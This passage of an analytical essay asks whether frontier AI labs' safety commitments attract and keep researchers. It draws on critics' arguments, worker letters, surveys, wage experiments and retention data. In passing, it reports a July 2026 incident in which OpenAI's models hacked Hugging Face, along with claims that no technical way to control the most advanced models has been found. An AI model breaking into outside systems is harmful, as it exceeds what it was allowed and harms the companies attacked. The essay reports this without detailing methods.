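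However, jobs with equal salaries are rarely equal in other ways. Two offers of $1 million can be worth very different amounts if one lab's shares are about to double, and they may come with different colleagues, projects and numbers of chips. Any of these differences could decide a researcher's choice instead of safety. Shazeer already had so much money that a higher salary probably mattered little to him, which should have left plenty of room for his values to influence his decision. But before he left, he seems to have been concerned about his team's share of the computers.

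## The view that commitments recruit people without restraining the company

Some critics of the labs agree with Amodei that safety work attracts recruits, but think this causes harm. Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, argues that a lab with a reputation for taking safety seriously can more easily hire "idealistic capability researchers", influence politicians and win customers. Ellen's examples include the kind of "pretty visualisations" that interpretability researchers produce.

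Critics call this safety-washing, which means using safety work to make a company seem more careful than it is. A former employee similarly called OpenAI's charter a smokescreen. The charge could be true even if an interpretability researcher and the executive who funds her both believe in her work, because its main effect may still be to attract engineers who build stronger models. Besley and Ghatak's theory predicts that the lab will get harder work from her and pay smaller bonuses as long as she believes in the mission, whether or not she is right.

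### The case against joining

The argument against working at a frontier lab, which Ellen and others have made mostly on internet forums about AI risk and charity, has four premises:

1. Frontier labs mainly produce more capable models, and nobody knows how to keep much more capable models under control.
2. Safety commitments bring in skilled people who would otherwise have worked outside the labs.
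3. These people speed up the development of dangerous models, even if the lab hired them to work on safety.
4. They can't change the company's course enough to make up for this.

Ellen argues that researchers working on general methods of containing a model can't keep pace, because engineers keep adding ways for it to interact with the outside world. Opinion inside the labs gives this some support. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, and reported that researchers had found no technical solution for controlling the most advanced models. But some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others were unconvinced and wanted to stop training new models.

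The critics' argument depends on safety commitments bringing in people who would otherwise have stayed at a university, a nonprofit or an ordinary software company. Nobody has counted these people, though Carlsmith, who left a foundation for Anthropic, may be one. An engineer who picks Anthropic over OpenAI because of Anthropic's safety plan would have built powerful models either way, so she adds no talent to the industry.

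Safety work can speed up development because the same method often makes a model both safer and easier to sell. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and the lab trains the model to give the answers they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop this method, which helped turn language models into popular chatbots. Ellen adds that research into a model's dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for building new ones. But if Karnofsky is right that the field would barely slow without the people who share his worries, they can't be speeding it up by much.

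Ellen doubts that insiders can steer a lab, because managers can order them to do work they never signed up for and fire them if they refuse. Insiders may also change their minds without noticing. In the forum discussion *Selling out to AI companies is bad*, one participant suspects that almost everyone at a lab thinks they influence their colleagues more than their colleagues influence them, although the influence people exert and receive must balance across the group. A few determined people could still influence many colleagues who have no firm opinion.

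### Job boards

Ellen also criticizes 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good. Its job board lists vacancies at frontier labs and describes its listings as "handpicked" to help readers tackle the world's most pressing problems. Ellen found roles there such as prompt engineer and IT support, which help a lab grow but have no obvious connection to safety. Readers can click through to an application without seeing the nonprofit's warnings about working at a lab. By this argument, the board gives labs both idealistic staff and credibility.

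A writer for 80,000 Hours replied that working at a lab can be the best career step for some readers, even in a role unrelated to safety. He pointed to an article in which the nonprofit urges "an enormous amount of care" before joining an organisation that might do great harm. The nonprofit had also removed one of the jobs Ellen complained about, an engineering role on a team handling human data, because it seemed more focused on capabilities than originally advertised.

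Much of this dispute is about presentation. Ellen suggested that every lab listing link to the advice on avoiding harm, just above the button that leads to the job. That would have very little downside even if 80,000 Hours is right about the jobs. Neither side says how many people have joined a lab through the board, or how many of them would have applied anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the board helps the labs.

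### Access, influence and replacement

People who defend joining a lab often say safety research needs frontier models. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company*, 80,000 Hours argues that much important safety, governance and security work happens inside these companies. The argument is strongest for research on unreleased models, which according to Mills are far more powerful than those the public can use. It is weaker for theoretical work and doesn't apply to an engineer who makes the product faster.

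Outsiders can sometimes get access too. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of an incident in July 2026 in which its models hacked the software company Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). But such access depends on the lab's permission, and someone still has to check models every day before anything goes wrong. If Ellen is right that nobody can control such models, even full access won't help.

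Another defence is that insiders can change a company's decisions. One commenter on Ellen's post argues that a company's staff tend to come to share the same beliefs, so it helps to have people inside who argue persuasively that the technology could kill everyone. The commenter thinks capabilities staff may be especially useful, because they see more of what the lab is building and colleagues can't dismiss their worries as a safety researcher's professional habit. This is plausible, but such an engineer spends every working day advancing the technology she fears and may only occasionally influence a decision. Critics in *Selling out to AI companies is bad* think people who want to be "in the room" would achieve more by speaking out and supporting regulation. Someone replying there grants that lab jobs may discourage people from speaking out, but says AI policy jobs can discourage them even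 more.

The third defence is that if worried people refuse these jobs, the labs will fill them with people who worry less. This is a good argument for one person deciding alone. Suppose an engineer would add 100 units of progress a year and the runner-up for the job would add 95. By taking the job, she adds only 5 units a year to the lab's progress, and she may care more about safety than the runner-up.

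This argument is less convincing when many people refuse together. Suppose 200 such engineers turn the lab down, and it has to hire from further down its list each time, so that the loss per job rises evenly from 5 units to 40. The lab then loses 4,500 units a year, over a fifth of what the 200 would have produced. Ellen makes the same point without numbers, comparing a boycott to a protest, which works better when more people turn up.

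This defence also fits awkwardly with the claim that insiders have influence. If a lab can easily replace an engineer, she can still try to persuade her managers, but they have little reason to fear her resignation.

### Leverage

If skilled people speed up a lab's work, as the critics argue, the lab should fear losing them, and they may be able to make it keep its promises by threatening to resign. Suppose delaying a release would cost a lab $50 million, and each engineer's resignation would cost it $2 million in lost work. If 40 engineers threaten to resign unless the lab delays the release, it saves $30 million by agreeing. If only 20 make the threat, it is cheaper to let them resign.

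OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023 that such a threat can work. After the board fired Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's 770 employees signed a letter calling for his return, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, and he got his job back. But they used their leverage to restore a chief executive, not to make the company more careful. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* notes that Jan Leike and three other employees known for their concern about safety appear not to have signed, although Leike did call on the board to resign. All four had left OpenAI by the following May. Such a threat is strongest when nearly all employees support it, and a minority worried about safety can't count on that support.

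### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, employees of several labs published an open letter, Pacing the Frontier (2026). They warned that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

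In the letter, the signatories neither demand that any employer slow down nor threaten to leave. They say that competition discourages each company from slowing down alone. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), a policy specialist who had spoken to many of them said "they don’t want a pause" but do want the option of one. Dean Ball, who signed at OpenAI, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's.

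*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a launch-day copy of the list with 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. In a post quoted in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* (thezvi), Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, later counted herself and 1,385 others, and said she was "guesstimating" that they made up 8 to 10% of all frontier lab employees.

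Her estimate implies a total workforce of about 14,000 to 17,000, which looks too low. In another post, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thezvi quotes Andrew Trask's LinkedIn-based estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together had about 26,000 employees. On the first evening, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, or about 4% overall. Even Wang's later count is only about 5% of Trask's total. She may have meant a narrower group, since LinkedIn's figures include people in sales and administration. But the signatories also include a recruiter and an account executive, so neither percentage is the share of researchers who signed. thezvi notes that the share was much higher among the best-known researchers.

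### Pressure on management, or agreement with it?

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the letter seems mostly to reflect agreement between staff and managers. Amodei and several of his co-founders signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed it within about a day. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that Anthropic had already called in June for "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Staff may have helped persuade their managers before the letter appeared, but Amodei's signature makes the letter poor evidence that staff pressured him.

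The organisers got over a thousand signatures partly because the letter asked for no sacrifice from the people who signed it or the companies that employ them. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, thought the letter played down the danger and should have mentioned the option to stop. thezvi thought many people would not have signed if it had included the word "stop".

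At Meta, by contrast, Zuckerberg publicly opposed this approach on the day the letter came out, while his chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed it, according to Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026). Meta's signatories were openly disagreeing with their boss, but only 62 had signed on the first day, and thezvi found xAI conspicuously absent. If safety commitments draw worried researchers to labs whose managers already share their worries, few will be left to apply pressure at the labs that need it most. The much higher share of signatories at Anthropic fits this explanation, although its staff also had less to fear from signing.

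Some employees did seem to see a risk. Nearly a quarter of the launch-day signatories withheld their names, perhaps because of their employers or to avoid online abuse. OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers that autumn. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, which the researchers called a pretext. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes Wang warning former colleagues that anyone who raises concerns "could be next". Whatever the reason for the firings, staff who believe her will be slower to challenge management.

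By November, the disagreement inside the labs had sharpened. Mills reported that several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and that staff feared executives would put profit first. Six days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios article, presents his announcement as confirming some of Mills's reporting.

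This is better evidence of leverage than the July letter, because the company gave something up. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But an Anthropic spokesperson had already mentioned delays to training in Mills's article, so the article's publication didn't cause them. Managers may have been responding to their staff, to the security problems, or to both. The most worried employees wanted much more, an end to the training of new models.

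### A costlier promise

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, proposes that researchers pledge to stop work on capabilities for a set number of months if enough people at every frontier lab make the same pledge. Their names would stay secret until enough people had pledged, so nobody would have to stop work alone.

The pledge would test how much researchers are willing to sacrifice, and its author says its failure would also be informative, because it would undermine the case for letting the industry regulate itself. The pledge faces large obstacles. Researchers could lose their jobs, and those on H-1B work visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. One commenter estimated that less trustworthy labs were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need support from xAI's staff as well.

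A researcher can also leave without waiting for anyone else. Jacob Coxon, who signed Pacing the Frontier while at Anthropic, later resigned. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi quotes the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who thinks it is no longer rational for anyone to do capabilities research at a frontier lab. Irving argues that the danger now justifies stopping alone, and that each person or lab that stops makes it easier for others to follow. Thezvi wasn't ready to go that far, but he said he would not be willing to help restart capabilities work at OpenAI without much stronger assurances.

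### If AI does the research

All this leverage depends on the labs needing their staff, and thezvi expects employees to lose it over time. Suppose AI agents take over so much of the work that each resignation costs the lab $500,000 instead of $2 million. The 40 engineers who could once force a $50 million delay could then threaten only $20 million in losses, and forcing the same delay would take more than 100 engineers.

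Anthropic disclosed in June that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom thezvi also quotes, says that several American companies are close to automating all of AI research and development, from generating data to designing new models.

But a lab can automate most of its coding and still depend heavily on its engineers. If agents write the code and a few people decide which experiments are worth running, those people may become harder to replace, at least until AI can make such decisions as well. The person who proposed the pledge thinks that the labs still need their researchers and that a walkout would slow them down, but accepts that this may not be true for much longer.

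Hiring figures don't yet show that labs need fewer people. OpenAI had about 1,700 employees in October 2024, according to Obsolete, and Trask found about 10,500 on LinkedIn in July 2026. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, and many of the new employees probably sell or support products. Growth also weakens employees' leverage, even without automation. In 2023, 700 people were nearly all of OpenAI's staff, but now they would be less than 7%.

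Safety staff may have less leverage than these figures suggest. If a lab pays for safety research partly to keep its best capabilities researchers happy, safety staff are protected only while those researchers care about safety and remain hard to replace. This is a problem for anyone who joins a lab planning to object when the danger becomes serious, because models dangerous enough to make her resign in protest may also be able to do her job.

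## What candidates say they value, and what they would give up for it

All three views depend on how much researchers care about safety when they choose a job. Several research teams have asked people related questions, about AI risk or about ethics at work. Economists have also tested whether real job seekers will accept less money from an employer that describes itself as socially responsible. None of the economists' subjects were choosing between AI labs, so the results may not hold for frontier researchers.

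### How worried researchers are

Most machine learning researchers want more work on safety. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of people who had published at two leading conferences. Of the 3,030 contacted, 524 answered in autumn 2019, and 68% of those said AI safety should have a higher priority than it did, up from 47% in a similar survey in 2016. Some of the rise may come from the wording. The 2019 questionnaire defined safety broadly enough to include making systems more robust and more likely to do what their operators intend, which almost any engineer wants.

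Questions about catastrophe divide researchers more. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), 36% of the natural language processing researchers surveyed agreed that AI could plausibly cause a disaster this century on the scale of all-out nuclear war. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Agreement averaged 4.71 out of 5 among safety researchers and a little under 4 among academics and engineers. Academics and engineers also leaned towards agreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks, while safety researchers firmly disagreed.

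These answers suggest that many engineers think the risks deserve attention but aren't especially alarmed. Someone with that attitude might well prefer a lab with a safety plan, but is less likely to give up much money for one.

People who worry about AI worry about different things. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three of 24 kinds of risk that concerned them most over the next five years. The most popular choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power, at 23.5%. A typical safety plan offers much more to a candidate who fears biological weapons than to one who fears that a few AI companies will become too powerful. The second candidate may think that joining a successful lab makes the problem worse.

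### What researchers say about employers' conduct

Zhang and colleagues also asked how much researchers trusted various organisations to develop advanced AI in the public interest. OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft were among the more trusted companies, and Facebook (now Meta) was the least trusted of the American ones. A company that researchers distrust may have to pay them more, which could be one reason, besides its lagging models, that Meta's offers in 2025 were so large.

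The part of the survey closest to a job decision concerned lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and kill targets on their own. Among researchers who opposed such work, three-quarters said they would avoid working on the project if their own organisation took it up, and 42% (31% of all respondents) said they would resign or threaten to resign. Because someone who threatens to resign may accept a compromise and stay, the survey doesn't show how many would actually leave.

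Avoiding the project was the more popular response, and it harms the company much less, because the company loses only one person's work on one project. Staff can sometimes get their way without leaving. In 2018, some 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a computer vision project for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew the contract.

### What job seekers rank first

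Surveys of job preferences are less encouraging for safety-minded employers. *Career Preferences of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020) surveyed recent AI PhD graduates of leading American universities between November 2019 and January 2020, and received 254 complete responses, a response rate of 11%. Between 64% and 70% of respondents rated each of four things extremely important in a job: opportunities to grow, colleagues and professional culture, interesting technical problems, and the freedom to pursue their own research. About half said the same of salary, location and social impact.

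Social impact mattered less when the graduates explained a decision they had already made. Each could name up to five considerations behind their first job after the doctorate. Even among American citizens, who cared more about social impact than foreign graduates did, only 42% named it. Part of the drop probably comes from the format, because respondents can rate everything as extremely important but can name only five considerations. The jobs on offer may also have differed little in social impact, so that even very idealistic graduates would have chosen between them for other reasons.

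The graduates saw social impact as the main attraction of working for a nonprofit, but only 34% were likely to consider such a job, compared with 68% for a job at a large company.

These answers are dated. The graduates ranked access to computing power and data near the bottom of their list, but by 2026 a shortage of chips had apparently helped drive a prominent researcher out of Google. Academics were also overrepresented. They made up 54% of the sample, while the same research centre's study of CVs found only 34% of such graduates in academia. People who stay at a university have shown that they will give up pay for research freedom, so the sample may understate how much money matters to those who join companies.

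In a newer survey, *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) asked 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States to rank what mattered in their job search. Pay came first, with an average rank of 2.31, followed by professional development (3.26), work-life balance (3.38), location (3.47) and workplace culture (4.09). Social and ethical concerns came last of the named considerations, at 5.01.

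A ranking shows the order of people's priorities but not how much they would give up for each one. A student who ranks ethics last may still refuse to work for a company she considers dangerous if ten others would pay her nearly as much. Another may rank it second and never face a choice in which it matters.

Abdalla and colleagues got closer to actual behaviour by comparing students' principles with their job applications. They asked about military use of the students' work, exploitative working conditions, environmental damage, invasion of privacy, and harm to mental health. For each issue, the strongest option was to say they would not apply to any company known to be involved. Among students in their final year or just graduated, 22% chose this option for privacy, 23% for mental health and 12.5% for military use. But 70% of the same group had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon,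 Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

When a student was concerned about an issue and had applied to a company connected with it, the researchers described what the company had done and asked whether this changed anything. Of these students, 55% said they were now less likely to apply. That share is modest, given that a researcher had just confronted them with an apparent inconsistency and saying yes was the easy answer. The group was also small, with only 12 to 17 people per issue answering the question about whether they had already known of the company's conduct.

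The students' explanations resemble those in the debate about joining AI labs. Some argued that the company would hire someone else. Others said that all big companies do such things, or that it depended on which team they joined. About a fifth of those who stood by their applications said that the salary and prestige outweighed their concerns. Canadians in particular often wrote that they were desperate for any job, which fits the weak market for junior engineers.

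Students also thought their peers cared less than they did. While 22% strongly objected to working for a company that invades privacy, only 1% thought this view was typical in their field. People who think they are alone in a concern may not mention it in an interview, so recruiters at most companies may underestimate how much candidates care about ethics. Anthropic selects for such concern, so candidates there may exaggerate it.

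In both the weapons survey and the student survey, many people cared more about their own part in the work than about the company as a whole. They would join or stay as long as someone else did the objectionable work. If AI researchers think this way, a lab can hire someone who disapproves of its general approach by offering them a harmless project, such as medical research, which might reassure them more than a safety plan would.

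Neither job survey asked about safety teams, safety plans or whistleblower policies. The five issues that Abdalla and colleagues chose don't include AI safety. "Social impact" in the survey of doctoral graduates could mean many things. For example, a researcher who wants AI to cure cancer as soon as possible would rate social impact extremely important, but might see a plan to delay risky models as an obstacle.

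### What workers have given up for a responsible employer

Job seekers reveal more about what they value by asking for less money than by filling in a questionnaire. In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) hired people through two online marketplaces and told only some of them about the employer's social responsibility. None knew they were in an experiment.

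Her first experiment involved 434 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for small sums. The job, interpreting an image, took about a minute. Some workers read about the employer's donations to charity before they named their price, and a control group did not. Each worker marked every payment from nothing to 30 cents that they would accept. A computer then drew a payment at random, and the worker got the job only if they had marked that amount. This gave workers a good reason to be honest, because someone who would accept 12 cents but claimed to need 20 would lose a job they wanted if the computer drew 15.

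Workers who had read about the donations would accept 14.0 cents on average, compared with 15.8 cents in the control group, a reduction Burbano estimates at about 12%. The evidence for this reduction is fairly weak, because chance alone would produce a gap this large more than one time in 20.

The highest-rated workers responded much more strongly. Workers with a perfect rating from past employers normally asked for about 7 cents more than the others, and reading about the donations removed about 6 cents of this premium. That would be good news for a frontier lab, since labs compete hardest for the best people. But only about 23 workers in the control group had a perfect rating, so a few unusual answers could have changed the result.

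In the second experiment, 79 freelancers applied for data entry work at a real startup. Those who read that the company wanted to benefit the community and the environment bid $73 on average, 44% less than the $131 average among the others. A few very high bids account for much of the gap. When Burbano removes the extreme bids and adjusts for differences between the applicants, it falls to around $30. The message also ended with the hope that applicants would "support us" in these efforts, which some may have taken as a request for a discount.

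The startup told applicants only about its intentions, without giving them a record of good conduct or any way to check, and they still lowered their bids. This somewhat supports the suspicion that a company can recruit with promises alone. But the freelancers had never heard of the startup and had little else to go on, while a researcher weighing an offer from OpenAI can read years of news about it and call a friend who works there.

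Burbano thinks workers accepted less money from an employer that gave to charity because they took the donations as a sign that it was trustworthy and would treat them fairly. Workers who said they saw the donations this way asked for almost 4 cents less than those who didn't, although she cautions that this is only a correlation. Similarly, an engineer who isn't afraid of AI might still prefer a lab that keeps its safety promises, because she expects it to keep its promises about her shares too.

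### Who cares most, and who doesn't

Averages can hide large differences between people. In *Polarizing Corporations*, Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues (2023) studied how job seekers on Catho, Brazil's largest job platform, view companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) practices. According to Colonnelli's summary of the project, participants rated invented job advertisements on a seven-point scale and in return received real ones that matched their preferences. A participant who pretended to care about the environment would therefore get advertisements she didn't want.

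On average, job seekers preferred companies with good ESG practices. The preference was strongest among highly educated, white and politically liberal people. A follow-up paper, *ESG Is The Most Polarizing Nonwage Amenity*, found that social groups disagreed more about ESG than about any other nonwage feature of a job. Women cared more than men about working from home, but otherwise the groups wanted much the same things.

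AI researchers are highly educated, so based on the Brazilian results, they might strongly prefer responsible labs. But people also disagree about AI safety, so a commitment that attracts one engineer may put off another.

Colonnelli and colleagues combined their results with Brazilian employment records to estimate ESG's effect on the whole labour market. According to Chicago Booth's *Skilled Workers Prefer Environmentally Conscious Companies*, the most productive companies were often short of staff and also more likely to plan ESG activities, so ESG moved workers to companies where they produced more. Skilled workers got most of the benefit, and wage differences grew by up to 4% compared with an economy without ESG. Safety commitments could likewise steer talent to the labs that are best at building powerful models, as those labs' critics fear.

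Some workers want extra pay to do a job they find immoral. In *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) used surveys, laboratory experiments and administrative records, and found that work people regard as immoral tends to pay more. They also found that people who are less troubled by such work are more likely to do it. A lab that most researchers consider reckless could therefore still find staff, much as Besley and Ghatak's theory implies. Schneider, Brun and Weber concluded in an earlier version of the paper (2020) that people seem to want to avoid doing such work themselves. This would explain why so many machine learning researchers said they would avoid a weapons project without leaving the company.

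### Why these results may not carry over to AI labs

Burbano's 12% amounted to less than two cents. For a researcher who earns $1 million a year, it would be $120,000, and nobody knows whether people who give up a little of a tiny payment would give up a similar share of a large one. A researcher also has more to lose by misjudging an employer than a freelancer, who loses a few days at most, because she may spend years at a lab and much of her pay depends on how its shares perform.

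Charitable giving also differs from a safety commitment because it doesn't change how employees do their jobs. Hardly anyone in an experiment on charitable giving has a reason to dislike what the employer does. A safety plan, however, can delay the model that a researcher has spent a year building, stop her from publishing, and let a rival take the lead. She might approve of the plan in principle and still want extra pay to work under it.

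A safety plan also addresses a danger that comes from the lab's own product. A candidate who takes the plan seriously has to consider why the lab needs one, and may decide that she doesn't want to work at any frontier lab. Workers can admire a company's donations without having any opinion about a task like image interpretation.

### The same candidate with two rival offers

Suppose a candidate would give up 10% of her pay to work at a lab whose safety commitments she trusts. That lab offers her $500,000 a year, and a rival she doesn't trust offers 5% more, or $525,000. To her, the rival's offer is as good as $472,500 at the trusted lab, so she turns it down. She gives up $25,000 a year, but she would have given up as much as about $55,000, because the rival would have needed to offer more than about $555,000 to win her.

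Now suppose the rival offers $1.5 million, three times the trusted lab's offer. To her, that is as good as $1.35 million at the trusted lab, far more than it has offered, so she goes to the rival. She cares about safety as much as before and would still have given up $150,000 a year for a lab she trusted, though her friends may conclude from her choice that she never cared.

Very large offers are a poor way to measure what researchers value. When a researcher accepts an offer from Meta for many times her current pay, this shows only that she values her current employer's safety commitments at less than the raise. Offers that differ by 5% or 10% would reveal much more, but journalists rarely write about those.

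The example also shows that a commitment can be worth more to a lab when it seems to matter less. The trusted lab could keep the candidate for a little over $1.35 million a year, while a lab with no such advantage would have to pay $1.5 million. The commitment would save it nearly $150,000 a year, compared with at most $25,000 when the rival offered only 5% more. But to keep her, the lab would have to pay another $850,000 a year.

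This assumes that a researcher would always give up the same percentage of her pay. She might instead have a fixed sum in mind, say $50,000, which would hardly matter beside an offer of $1.5 million. Or she might give up a larger share as she gets richer, because the second million changes her life less than the first. In that case, very high pay across the industry would gradually make safety more important to researchers. The experiments in online marketplaces can't distinguish between these possibilities, because they involved only small amounts of money.

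### An experiment that could settle the question

A survey could measure how much candidates value a safety commitment by asking people at frontier labs, and people with offers from them, to choose between pairs of hypothetical jobs. Each job would have a salary, a grant of shares, a supply of chips, a type of project and a description of future colleagues. Some would also come with a safety plan, a strong safety team or a protected channel for reporting concerns. The survey would combine these features at random, so that the labs with safety plans were no richer or more prestigious on average than the others. Because safety would be only one feature among many, participants would find it harder to guess what answers the survey's designers wanted.

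Economists usually analyse choices between jobs by giving each job a score. If one job scores d points more than the other, a participant picks it with a probability of 1/(1 + e^−d). Suppose the score is four times the natural logarithm of the salary, plus 0.42 points if the lab has a safety plan. When two jobs pay the same, 60% of participants choose the one with the plan. If the job without the plan pays 5% more, 56% choose the job with the plan, but if it pays three times as much, about 2% do.

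By these numbers, a pay cut of w cancels out the plan's appeal when 4 ln(1 − w) + 0.42 = 0, which makes w about 10%. Here, even a modest majority of 60 to 40 corresponds to a willingness to give up about a tenth of one's salary.

An average of 10% could mean that everyone would give up 10% of their pay, or that one researcher in five would give up half her pay and the others nothing. In the second case, a lab with a safety plan could keep that one researcher unless a rival paid her more than double, and the plan would make no difference to anyone else. The experimenters would therefore have to recruit enough people to report the whole range of answers, and to report safety and capabilities staff separately. If capabilities staff would give up only 1% or 2%, ordinary differences in pay would nearly always outweigh a safety plan for them.

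Participants would also need a reason to answer honestly. The Brazilian approach might work, with a neutral recruiter introducing participants to real employers whose jobs resemble the ones they chose. There are only a few frontier labs, so the matches would be rough. Including startups, universities and nonprofits would help, and would also show whether safety commitments draw people into the labs from elsewhere, as the critics fear.

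A lab could run a simpler test on its own by sending recruiting messages to researchers, mentioning its safety plan in a random half of them, and comparing the reply rates. If 20% normally reply and mentioning the plan raises this to 24%, the lab would need to send each version to about 1,700 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That may be more senior researchers than it could sensibly approach. The replies would also show only who is interested in talking, and a lab might not want to share a finding that its safety plan had no effect on recruiting.

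Asking candidates to choose between invented jobs also lets experimenters vary the commitment itself. One version could be a published plan that the lab can rewrite whenever it likes. Another could give an outside body the power to block a release, and a third could describe a plan that has already made the lab delay a product. Competition for talent gives labs a reason to adopt the stricter versions only if candidates would give up more pay for them than for the rewritable plan.

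## Where researchers move and how long they stay

Career records show which labs people chose to work for, whereas surveys use hypothetical jobs and wage experiments involve small payments. The most widely quoted figures come from SignalFire (2025), which keeps a database of more than 650 million people's careers. It reported that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. For every engineer who left Anthropic for OpenAI, eight moved in the opposite direction. The equivalent ratio for DeepMind was nearly 11 to 1.

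Anthropic, the lab best known for caution, came first on every measure. This seems to support the view that safety commitments win talent, though SignalFire's explanation has changed. In May 2025 it credited Anthropic's culture and product, and didn't mention safety. In July, in the article it wrote with one of Anthropic's recruiters, it called the company's mission the main reason people stay. The retention figure was the same both times, and the only new evidence about motives was the recruiter's account.

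### How SignalFire got its figures

SignalFire took its dates from public LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and often fail to update. Two engineers who reportedly left Anthropic for Meta in 2025 had not yet updated their profiles, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Until they do, they count as still working at Anthropic. Profiles also rarely show whether someone resigned or was laid off.

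LinkedIn doesn't list Meta's AI division separately, so SignalFire's figure for Meta covers the whole company and is weak evidence about AI researchers. SignalFire left out xAI because the lab was too new.

SignalFire invests in young companies that build products with AI. The investments it names, such as Grammarly, include no frontier lab, but the list is incomplete. Its interest in publicity is more obvious, since it uses the report to advertise its database to startups.

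A bigger problem is that Anthropic's 80% retention rate is based on a small group. TechRepublic reports that these employees were hired between 2021 and early 2023. Anthropic had only 85 employees at the start of 2023 and grew to 300 that year, according to Pasricha in *Pro Weekly*, so the rate probably covers between 100 and 150 people. If it covers 120, two or three more departures would have brought Anthropic level with DeepMind. The gap with OpenAI would be about 16 people, which is harder to attribute to chance.

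These people also joined before Anthropic published its first safety plan in September 2023, so the plan can't have attracted them, though it may have helped to keep them. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees by September 2026, according to thezvi's review of its stock market filing, and nobody has published a retention rate for the thousands who joined after the plan came out.

The retention rates cover all employees, so they also depend on each lab's mix of jobs. In its 2026 report, SignalFire found that about 9% of engineers at 12 large technology companies leave each year, compared with 13% of sales staff and designers. At those rates, a company would keep 83% of its engineers and 76% of its sales staff over two years. That gap is more than three times the gap between Anthropic's and DeepMind's retention rates.

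### Why a ratio of moves misleads

Suppose lab A has 2,000 engineers and lab B has 500. In one year, 2% of A's engineers go to B and 1% of B's go to A. That makes 40 moves from A to B and 5 from B to A, a ratio of 8 to 1, even though A's engineers were only twice as likely to switch. If both rates were 1%, the ratio would still be 4 to 1, because A has four times as many engineers who could leave.

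News coverage tends to treat the ratio of moves between two labs as if it described how likely individuals are to move. Fortune (2025), for example, wrote that OpenAI's engineers were "eight times more likely to leave the company for Anthropic" than the reverse. SignalFire used similar words and didn't say whether it had adjusted for the labs' sizes. It attributed part of the DeepMind ratio to that lab's larger team, which suggests that it hadn't.

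Pasricha's headcounts allow a rough correction for company size. OpenAI was about 4.4 times as large as Anthropic early in 2023 and 2.6 times as large later that year. Dividing the eightfold difference by these ratios suggests that an OpenAI employee was between two and three times as likely to move to Anthropic as an Anthropic employee was to move to OpenAI. The headcounts include people who aren't engineers, and some of the moves probably happened in 2024, so the true ratio could be somewhat different.

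SignalFire also gave no counts, so the ratio of 11 to 1 could mean 110 engineers against 10, or 11 against one. In the second case, one more move to DeepMind would halve the ratio.

### Accepted offers

SignalFire put the offer acceptance rate for Anthropic's technical roles at 88%. A lab's size doesn't distort this measure, but SignalFire didn't say how many offers it covered or over what period, and it gave no rates for other labs. We therefore can't tell whether 88% is unusual for a lab that pays well and is growing fast.

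A lab can also raise its acceptance rate without becoming more attractive to candidates. Suppose 100 candidates pass its interviews and half of them would accept a job. If the lab makes all of them offers, its acceptance rate is 50%. If recruiters first ask candidates how interested they are and drop 43 of the 50 who would decline, the lab makes 57 offers and 88% are accepted, but it hires the same 50 people.

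Data on how candidates choose between offers from two labs would be more useful. If 100 people had offers from both Anthropic and OpenAI and 70 chose Anthropic, that would show a preference between the two jobs, regardless of either company's size. The labs' recruiters presumably know many of these choices, but no lab has published them.

### Newer figures

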